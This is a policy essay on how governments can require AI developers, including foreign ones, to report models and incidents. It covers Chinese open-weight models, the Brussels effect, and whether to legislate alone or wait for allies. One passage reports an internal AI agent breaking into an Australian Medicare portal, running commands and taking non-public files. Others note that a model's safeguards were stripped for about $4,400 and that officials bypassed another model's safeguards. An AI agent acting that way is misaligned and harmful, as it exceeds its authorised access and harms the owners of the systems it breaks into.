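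South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. This could apply to almost anyone, but officials have to prove the effect. A developer whose model people download doesn't know who is running it, and may learn that it had a duty only after something has gone wrong.

American federal proposals paid more attention to where training happens, as in the plan to make cloud companies report their foreign customers. Those reports would have been valuable because they didn't come from the developer. But training is easy to move. A foreign laboratory that rents 10,000 chips for a total of 30 days, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, performs about 10^25 operations. If it divides the training into three equal stages and runs each with a different cloud company in a different country, each company sees only about 3.5 × 10^24. The rule would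 not cover a foreign laboratory that trains on its own chips at home.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer without reference to location, so the courts would have to decide whether the law covers a foreign developer. They would probably consider how much business the developer does in the state.

A local representative gives officials someone to contact. Under the AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint one before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If it thinks the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, which could be the most useful warning officials get. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

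South Korea requires foreign companies without a Korean address to appoint a representative only if they are large. The size thresholds include worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won and a daily average of one million Korean users. The representative files the company's safety results with the ministry, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. The maximum fine for not appointing one is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company with no assets in South Korea could ignore it.

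### Chinese models that American firms download

All of these connections are weakest when people download a model from a company with no local office, staff or customers. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American firms' use of such models from China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In their joint inquiry, the committees received documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

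Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A rule based on sales would therefore miss this use. Alibaba also couldn't report how many Americans use its models through Airbnb, since it doesn't run the servers. A rule based on training in the United States would miss a model trained in China.

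Anysphere's case is harder still, because an official who relied on product names would not have known that a product with an American name contained a Chinese model. The company built Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent developer identified the base model.

It is hard to say how common such uses are. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times. The committees called the three companies illustrative, and the chairs wanted restrictions on Chinese models.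 Their report is good evidence that the gap exists but weaker evidence of its size.

Some of the models in the gap are dangerous. The committees report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a company already under US export restrictions, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400. A developer's report on its safeguards would give officials little information about a copy with those safeguards removed.

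Compute thresholds would exclude some of these models even if the law could reach their developers. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That implies about 3 × 10^24 operations of training compute, less than a third of the EU threshold.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes two of the chairs' 12 recommendations that would help a reporting office: a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. This would put the duty on the American company, which officials can reach. The company could state its base model and version, how it changed the model and where it runs it. A statute would need a minimum amount of spending or use to keep the list manageable, since DoorDash alone had deployed 25 Chinese model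 families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

The American company couldn't report how the Chinese developer tested the model or what went wrong elsewhere. But a government can download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's cooperation. The US standards institute has already evaluated Zhipu's model this way. The chairs recommend doing so systematically, and a bill before Congress would have the government publicise the risks of Chinese open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Government tests can't replace advance notice of a training run or reports of near misses, so officials would depend on the developer's goodwill for both.

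One objection is that a rule which binds only the companies a government can reach will drive customers to the others. An article on the national security site War on the Rocks warns that compliance burdens could push software developers towards less regulated alternatives, including models hosted in China. This is a fair worry about expensive rules but a weak argument against reporting alone, which costs a large developer less than 0.1% of its revenue. The committees found that firms choose Chinese models because they are cheap, customisable and perform almost as well as the best American models.

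### Four ways to respond

A foreign provider covered by a country's rule can comply everywhere, comply only in that country, delay or withhold its product there, or ignore the rule. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) sets out the conditions for most of these choices. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies apply them worldwide or because other governments copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung studied the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, but they expected such models to be affected if the law came to cover them.

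In their account, five conditions make a company more likely to stay in the EU and apply its rules worldwide:

- The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry.
- The EU's rule is stricter than others in at least some respects.
- The regulator can write clear rules and punish violations.
- Buyers and sellers don't react much to changes in price or quality.
- Keeping separate versions of a product is expensive.

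A company that stays then compares its profits outside the EU. It will sell the compliant version everywhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is what the compliant version earns outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of complying there. R₂ and V₂ are the same amounts for a separate version. F is the fixed cost of making that version meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of duplicated work.

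Suppose a company would have $1 billion in sales outside the EU whether it sold one version of its product worldwide or a separate version outside the EU. Following the EU's rule outside the EU would cost $2 million, while keeping two versions would cost $10 million in duplicated work. If we ignore other countries' rules, the company makes $998 million with one version and $990 million with two, so it follows the EU's rule everywhere. If the rule also made the product slightly worse and reduced sales outside the EU by 2%, the company would make only $978 million with one version, so it would keep two.

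A reporting rule barely changes the product, so R₁ and R₂ are almost equal and the case for one version is strong. A developer that tests a model for the EU has also tested the model it sells in Brazil, and anyone can read a safety framework once the developer has published it. But other governments don't automatically see a confidential filing. For example, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but California did not require a report. Developers will therefore probably file confidential information only where the law requires it, so a country that wants the same filing has to ask for it.

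There is good evidence that companies have applied EU data protection rules worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the EU's rights to erase their data and to move it elsewhere. The evidence for AI reporting is weaker. The leading developers each publish a single safety framework for the whole world, but most did so before the EU's duties applied, and California's law now requires a framework too.

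American states have copied each other rather than the EU. New York and Illinois took their thresholds and incident categories largely from California. Siegmann and Anderljung had raised the possibility of a "California effect" on federal law, and the pending federal bills suggest they were right to raise it.

**Withholding the product.** A company leaves a market when the profit it expects there no longer covers the cost of the rules. The EU is large enough that few developers would leave over a report. A smaller country can impose less cost before providers leave. Suppose a provider makes a profit of $1 million a year in such a country, before the cost of the rules. If a report costs $420,000, the top of the range for New York, the provider stays. If the country also requires a separate local audit for $700,000, the provider loses money and leaves. Siegmann and Anderljung also expect some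 companies to stay but take longer to launch products.

Siegmann and Anderljung note that without enforcement, companies may not comply even inside the EU. In their data protection example, the number of fines rose from an estimated 91 in the first year to a total of 990 by the end of 2021. But by one count, 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved.

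App stores give a government some power over an AI developer with no local office, but only over its app. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a representative in February 2025, suspended new downloads of its app while it dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns, and resumed them in April. People in both countries could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

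Developers that don't sign all of the EU's Code of Practice must still file the reports the AI Act requires if they place a covered model on the EU market. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The refusals show that companies will reject a voluntary code they dislike, but Meta did not leave Europe over it.

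### What delayed AI products in Europe

Reporting duties for AI models did not cause the best-known cases of AI products reaching Europe late or not at all, though critics of EU regulation often cite such cases.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere | Privacy law |
| Meta AI assistant | Launch paused in June 2024; began in March 2025 | Privacy law, over training on users' posts |
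| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 exclude people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, during the same privacy dispute |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, about twelve weeks after the United States | No specific rule named |

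The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after every date in the table, so they can't have caused these delays directly. The prospect of them may still have made Meta more cautious. No company appears to have publicly blamed the duties for a late release since then, but this is only weak evidence that the duties don't delay releases, because companies often give no reason for a delay, as with Sora.

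Bard's delay came closest to being about paperwork. Ireland's privacy regulator said that Google had not shown it Bard's data protection assessment. Google could fix that by supplying documents, and Bard launched a month later. Meta's dispute was about what it could train on, which is much harder to change after training. Siegmann and Anderljung make a similar distinction between rules that require changes to the foundations of a system and rules that a company can satisfy late in development. A company can satisfy a reporting duty late in development unless officials can hold up the launch while they read the report.

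### Retaliation, secrets and access

A government that regulates foreign AI companies mostly regulates American ones, and the United States has threatened to retaliate against digital rules it dislikes. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that proposed tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations on American technology companies. That August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips. The US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice in April 2025. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in retaliation for the EU's treatment of American firms.

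Such threats can work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But taxes and competition fines cost American companies billions of dollars, whereas a report costs very little, and no country appears to have faced a tariff over an AI reporting duty. Drafters can lower the risk by using size and compute thresholds that apply equally to domestic and foreign companies. Equal treatment helps more before a trade tribunal than in a political dispute, since a high enough threshold may still cover only American companies.

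Test results can also reach a foreign state that the developer's own government doesn't trust. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Microsoft has suggested that this rule helps explain Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. A similar rule for AI models could give those hackers a list of attacks that get past a model's safeguards.

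The EU is a much friendlier recipient, but its AI Office still holds reports on what American models can do. The AI Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements, and the US government may reasonably ask who those regulators are. Collecting only the scores, without the attack methods, would avoid much of this dispute.

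The developer's home government can disrupt access far more than a foreign reporting rule can. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

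*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and called the order disproportionate. The order applied by nationality, not location, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. Foreign businesses and public bodies that had begun using the models lost access to them, and their own governments had no say.

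The directive affects what foreign governments can expect from a reporting rule, though it was not one itself. A developer that finds a weakness in its safeguards now has reason to fear losing its foreign customers if it reports the weakness to any government, at home or abroad. Foreign governments have also learned that an American model can suddenly become unavailable, which makes downloadable models more attractive, including the Chinese ones that are hardest to bring under a reporting rule.

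### The Medicare breach

A model can also cause harm in a country where nobody has a duty to report it, as happened in Australia in June 2026. The account below comes mostly from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them by date.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal that Services Australia, a government agency, runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*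 (Coker, 2026) confirms that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. It also read program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia uses for cybersecurity tips from the public, described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing.

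The Australian government was also slow. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived and three months after the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Hollingworth also reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

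No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in. The country's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to notify, and its critical infrastructure law requires whoever runs the system to do so. Neither covers the developer of the agent that broke in. California's law would not have required a report because nobody died or suffered a serious injury, and any report would have gone to an office in Sacramento. If the EU Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, but to Brussels rather than to Australian authorities.

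The government set up a taskforce and ordered agencies to conduct a rapid review. Information Age reports that the breach has also strengthened the Labor government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. This is a considerable change from its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied on existing laws and dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails.

The Australian law should require providers to report an incident if the affected system is in Australia, regardless of how much compute the model used or whether the model is sold there. The EU's market test would not be enough, because although OpenAI sells to Australians, the agent in the Medicare case was an internal one it had not offered them. Routine reports can still depend on whether a model is on the Australian market, since Australia has little need for regular paperwork on models that nobody there can use.

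A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to send its notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But if staff check the inbox only once a day, they might not see a notice until the next day, so the law should also name an office that answers at any hour. It should require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system directly, too. Australia could enforce such a law against OpenAI because the company wants to keep its Australian customers, but it would have little power over a developer with no customers there.

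Even a willing developer can't report misuse it has no way to detect. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the House committee chairs cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek would have had no logs of the attack, so requiring it to report misuse would have produced no report. The banks would have to report the attack themselves, and investigators would have to work out which model the attacker used.

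## Deciding whether to act alone or with allies first

After the Medicare breach, Australia could write its own incident rule at once or first agree terms with other governments that depend on the same American companies. Britain faces a similar choice, and its ministers want an international agreement before any dedicated domestic law. They hope to get one through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A cross-party committee of MPs wants Parliament to start legislating now.

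### The case for agreeing first

Differences between national rules are hard to remove once officials and companies have built their work around them. In 2023 the US and the EU chose compute thresholds that differed by a factor of ten, and the thresholds in American state laws still differ from the EU's by that much. If governments agreed on definitions before legislating, developers would not have to work out separately for each country which models and incidents to report, and officials could add up incident counts across countries.

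Small countries would gain bargaining power by coordinating. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $1 million a year in each of ten small countries. If each country requires its own $420,000 report and $700,000 audit, the developer would have to pay $1.12 million per country and will leave all ten. If the countries accept one report and one audit between them, it pays $1.12 million out of a total profit of $10 million and stays. The profits are invented, but the arithmetic is similar for any cost that a company has to pay once per rule.

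A shared rule also gives companies less reason to move work between member countries or to withhold a product from the strictest one. A foreign government that dislikes the rule would have to retaliate against the whole group.

A government can start collecting reports on its own, but it needs an agreement with an ally to share them. A reporting office may want to warn an ally about an agent that threatens both countries, and the ally's staff may need to read the original filing. The two governments have to agree who may open it, how they will store it and whether prosecutors may use it. It is better to settle these terms before the first sensitive report arrives, because a company that filed under one promise of confidentiality can fairly object if the office later changes it.

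Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, made the case for coordination in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. He said that no country could pass a law regulating frontier AI on its own, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026), a Press Association story on the same interview, quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

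Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and find three other reasons why researchers favour treaties. Governments will probably need each other's help to check compliance, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Harm from AI crosses borders. And competing countries may neglect safety unless they all accept the same limits.

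These reasons are much stronger for a rule that limits training than for one that requires a report. A report costs a large developer less than 0.1% of its revenue, so requiring one would hardly set a country back in a race. Harm that crosses borders is a good reason for countries to cooperate, but they have little reason to wait for each other before requiring reports. An Australian duty to report would have helped Australian officials in August 2026 whether or not Japan had one. The point about checking does apply to reporting, because an office can't inspect a foreign data centre without help.

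Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that goes much further than a reporting rule. It would subject developers above a compute threshold to audits and allow an international network of AI safety institutes to pause development. A government could support that treaty and still pass a domestic reporting rule first.

### The case for acting first

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons thinks the information is needed now. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of statutory powers to access models. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure when something goes wrong. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, believes British legislators could still impose conditions on companies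 that want to sell AI in the country, according to Constantin.

The committee also wants a global convention on AI safety in 2027 and has called for evidence on how Britain could secure one. It therefore disagrees with ministers more about the order of the steps than about the goal.

Talks can also fail, or end in something too vague to use. In September 2026 a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), a personal newsletter and therefore a weak source, adds that a G20 meeting that month approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" governance and that China signed on. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House,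 supports Britain's attempt to lead but says it needs both the United States and China to take part. If either can block an agreement, a country that waits for one before legislating also lets them block its own law.

The American position may have softened since September. In October the White House demanded incident reports from developers, and countries could adopt a common duty to report without creating a new international body. But even people who want a treaty disagree widely about its terms. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

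Slow talks create another problem when countries are negotiating a compute threshold. If training methods keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a threshold proposed at the start of two years of talks would be 36 times too high to catch the same capabilities by the end. One of the treaty proposals would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, which would help if they could agree each time.

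Supporters of acting first also expect others to copy a law that works. New York and Illinois copied California's, and Illinois's governor signed its act about nine months after California's governor signed SB 53. But they also copied the compute threshold and the incident categories that left the Hugging Face breach unreported. A country that hopes to set an example should spend some time testing its definitions before it publishes them, because other countries may copy those too.

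Finally, a government can correct a reporting duty more easily than a ban. If it wrongly bans a model, the developer loses customers it may never win back and users lose a tool they relied on, whereas the office can delete a pointless question from a form the next quarter. But the government can't undo the harm if a secret, such as a training method, leaks from its servers. A country that acts alone should therefore begin with facts that would do little harm if leaked, and wait to collect the most sensitive ones until it has agreed with its allies how to protect and share them.

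### A test for waiting

A government can weigh these arguments using algebra. Let V be the yearly value of the reports, T the number of years the government would wait, and G the gain from having a common rule with other countries. Let p be the chance of reaching that common rule if the government waits, and q the chance if it acts first.

If the government acts first, it gets T years of reports that it would otherwise have missed, plus a chance q of the gain. That is worth TV + qG. If it waits, it expects pG. After T years it has reports either way, because it passes its own rule if the talks have failed, so the later years cancel out. Waiting pays only if

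(p − q)G > TV

Suppose a common rule is worth G = 10, and its chance of being adopted is p = 0.6 if the government waits for allies and q = 0.4 if it acts first. Each year of reports is worth V = 3, and waiting takes T = 2 years. Waiting raises the chance of a common rule by 0.2, which is worth 2, but loses two years of reports worth 6, so in this example the government should act first. All these numbers are invented, and G and V matter only relative to each other.

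| Case | G | p | q | V | T | Gain from waiting, (p − q)G | Cost of waiting, TV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Act first |
| Talks take six months | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Reports are worth little | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | Wait |
| Common rule is worth much more | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | Wait |
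| Acting first spoils the talks | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | Wait |
| Acting first helps the talks | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 6 | Act first |

If only one input changes from the starting case, waiting becomes the better choice if the talks take less than eight months, the reports are worth less than 1 a year, or the common rule is worth more than 30. Raising p alone can't change the answer, because even if waiting made agreement certain, the gain would be 0.6 × 10 = 6, which only equals the loss from waiting.

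The last row of the table matters most, because nobody knows whether acting first makes an agreement less likely. If other governments copy a law that already works, q may be higher than p. When q is higher than p, the gain from waiting is negative, however large G is.

The formula leaves out the loss that worries Reynolds, which is that companies may withhold their models from a country that acts alone. If acting alone creates a probability r of this happening, and the country would lose A as a result, waiting is better when (p − q)G + rA > TV. In the starting case, rA would have to exceed 4. If A is 20, the government should wait only if it thinks the chance of losing access is above 20%. That is a high probability for a rule that requires only a form and a phone call, but it might be realistic for compulsory testing before release.

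The test also assumes that a government without a rule learns nothing. If companies already volunteer information worth v a year, the loss from waiting falls to T(V − v). In the starting case, waiting is the better choice once v exceeds 2, which means the voluntary scheme provides more than two-thirds of what a mandatory one would.

Officials who use the test should be most careful with T, because negotiators tend to underestimate how long talks will take. The formula also leaves out the years already spent waiting, so it may favour waiting each time a government applies it, even though the total delay would have looked far too long at the start. Governments can guard against this by setting a date in advance for giving up on the talks.

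### The 2023 thresholds and convergence without a treaty

A country that acts first can influence other countries' rules, but they may not adopt the same threshold. When Executive Order 14110 set its threshold in October 2023, EU negotiators were working on their own rules for the largest models. CSIS reports that the American figure became a benchmark for them, but in the political deal they reached in December, they chose a threshold one-tenth as high.

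Following the Americans, negotiators in Brussels accepted the fairly new idea that a law could sort models by training compute, but they chose a lower threshold that would cover more models. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) noted the mismatch the following summer in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They also noted that the EU required developers to carry out certain tests, whereas the American order only required them to report tests they had done.

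A country that acts first may also reverse course. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after only fifteen months, leaving the EU with the stricter rule and no American partner. But California, New York and Illinois wrote the order's 10^26 figure into their statutes, so even a short-lived rule can give later legislators a starting point.

CSIS compared nine frameworks from the American states, the EU, an international summit and Anthropic, and found that they had converged on four measures without a treaty. These measures have developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. CSIS doubts that the EU exported these ideas through a Brussels effect. It thinks the rules developed together because largely the same people worked on all of them.

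Some of the same people were involved in AI rulemaking in both California and the EU. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after the governor vetoed it, began chairing the group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI advised legislators in every case, and some of the same campaign groups took part in both Europe and America, sometimes with funding from the same donors.

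This account is plausible, but overlapping membership doesn't prove that the experts caused the rules to converge. Legislators may have written down what the leading companies were already doing, in which case the experts mattered less. CSIS itself suspects a "lock-in effect" among the American states, because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards SB 53 once California settled its text. A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, uses the same basic measures.

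Either explanation raises q in the waiting test. A country that passes a reporting rule today will probably end up with rules close to its neighbours', because it will consult the same experts and companies. The gain from a formal agreement, G, is also smaller if informal contacts have already produced part of that gain.

Despite the informal process, the frameworks still differ on which models they cover, which risks count and how much harm makes an incident reportable. A company has to know all of this before it fills in a form. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator and notes that people from poorer countries had almost no part in choosing them. A government that wants matching definitions will have to negotiate for them, either before or after it legislates.

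### Britain's postponed bill

Britain has been waiting longer than its ministers' recent statements suggest. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan that July. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill in the drafting stage that would address public safety risks from frontier AI. The government announced the bill nearly two and a half years ago and has still not introduced it.

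The government's reasons for delaying the bill have changed. Press reports in February 2025 said ministers had held it back to stay close to the new Trump administration. By June, the explanation was that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. In December, a minister told MPs that the government wanted to balance growth with safety and remain adaptable (Parallel Parliament, 2025, a site that republishes debates). Ministers now cite the need for international agreement and the risk of losing access to models. Each reason may have been sincere, but a government that keeps changing its reasons for a delay probably has some other difficulty with the bill.

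Pressure to act has grown. In June 2026, members of the House of Lords discussed a bill covering every sector, and one proposed that a committee of both Houses take evidence on it before it is introduced (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

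Ministers worry most about the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models, often before release. Companies allow this testing voluntarily, and Constantin cites a *Guardian* report that officials fear a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American models. Losing that access would be serious because the institute gives Britain information that most governments don't have. For example, it recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

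Yet Britain nearly had this problem without passing a law. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had spent the past few weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to retain the institute's access. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This access is fragile if it takes weeks of diplomacy to keep, which supports Reynolds's caution. But the episode also suggests that holding back from legislation doesn't secure access.

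Reynolds's argument was about laws that slow AI development or require testing, and it is weaker against a duty to report. South Korea and California have each passed a reporting rule alone, and no developer appears to have withdrawn a model from either place as a result. Britain could reduce the risk further by sending mandatory reports to a separate office and leaving the institute to run voluntary tests, with no power to fine anyone. Companies would then have little reason to refuse the institute access to their models.

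The government is pursuing reporting in two other ways. Its proposed Manchester Compact, an agreement for the G20, would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). At home, Narayan said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could help people identify and report near misses. The bill mainly protects essential services such as health, energy and water.

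Smith's comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a new government clause for the same bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is right, the government has asked for stronger powers over foreign developers than a reporting rule would need, while its business secretary warns that such powers could drive them away. The clause was only a proposal in October, and ministers may intend to hold it in reserve.

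Waiting for the compact would save Britain less legislative work than it seems to, because a G20 agreement doesn't bind companies and Parliament would still have to pass a law. If the G20 agreed terms at the end of 2027 and Parliament then took a year, reports would begin in early 2029. If Parliament began in January 2027 and also took a year, they would begin in early 2028. The delay, T, is then at least one year, and in the starting case even a one-year delay loses 3, more than the 2 gained.

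Voluntary testing already gives the institute a good deal of information about what new models can do, so a law requiring companies to share test results would add little. But the institute has no right to hear about incidents, near misses or models that companies never offer for testing. This is an argument for passing a narrow British law on those subjects now and waiting before legislating on anything else.

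### Canada, Japan and South Korea

Canada tried to act early and failed for domestic reasons. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to tell a minister if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The government left many definitions to later regulations, which critics disliked, and put the act in the same bill as a large privacy reform. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. The minister who took charge of AI that spring favoured a lighter approach, and as of December 2026 Canada appears to have no mandatory reporting rule for large models. It has had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI since 2023.

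Canada's experience shows that a government can't always pass a law when it chooses, as the waiting test assumes. If a bill has a one-in-three chance of passing, the expected value of early reports in the starting case falls from 6 to 2, which equals the gain from waiting. A government can improve the odds by keeping the reporting rule short and separate from more controversial subjects.

Japan worked with its allies first. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI that October. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a common form for companies to report on the code in February 2025. Moving from the code to the form took about fifteen months, even though reporting was voluntary.

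Japan's own law followed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. It directs businesses to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but it contains no fines. As of December 2026, Japan has a law on AI and a common reporting form, but it cannot compel an unwilling developer to report. This may work well enough with Japanese companies, which have more reason to stay on good terms with their ministries than a foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo does.

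South Korea passed a binding law, the AI Basic Act, without waiting for other countries. It took effect in January 2026, but the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. As of December 2026, the law's duties apply, but fines can't begin until January 2027 at the earliest.

The grace period gives companies time to learn the rule and the ministry time to adjust its guidance if other countries settle on something different. The country probably missed few reports because of it, since in September 2025 the ministry knew of no model that met the law's narrow test. A country with a lower threshold would miss more reports in a year without penalties. It could keep the grace period for late or incomplete routine reports and enforce the duty to report incidents from the first day.

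### Middle courses

A government has several options between passing a complete law now and waiting for a treaty. It can act at once and set a date to review the rule, or pass a law that takes effect only when partners join. It can also begin with a confidential pilot, or agree on a common reporting form with other governments and then legislate.

The totals below compare these options using the same invented numbers. Each total is the value of the reports received in the first two years plus the expected gain from a common rule, with G = 10. The probabilities are guesses about how each option would affect the talks.

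| Course | Share of two years' reports received | Chance of a common rule | Total if V = 3 | Total if V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with a review date | All | 0.4 | 10 | 6 |
| Spend six months agreeing a form, then act | Three-quarters | 0.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Run a confidential pilot during the talks | Half | 0.6 | 9 | 7 |
| Pass the law now, start within a year | Half | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Wait for full agreement | None | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |

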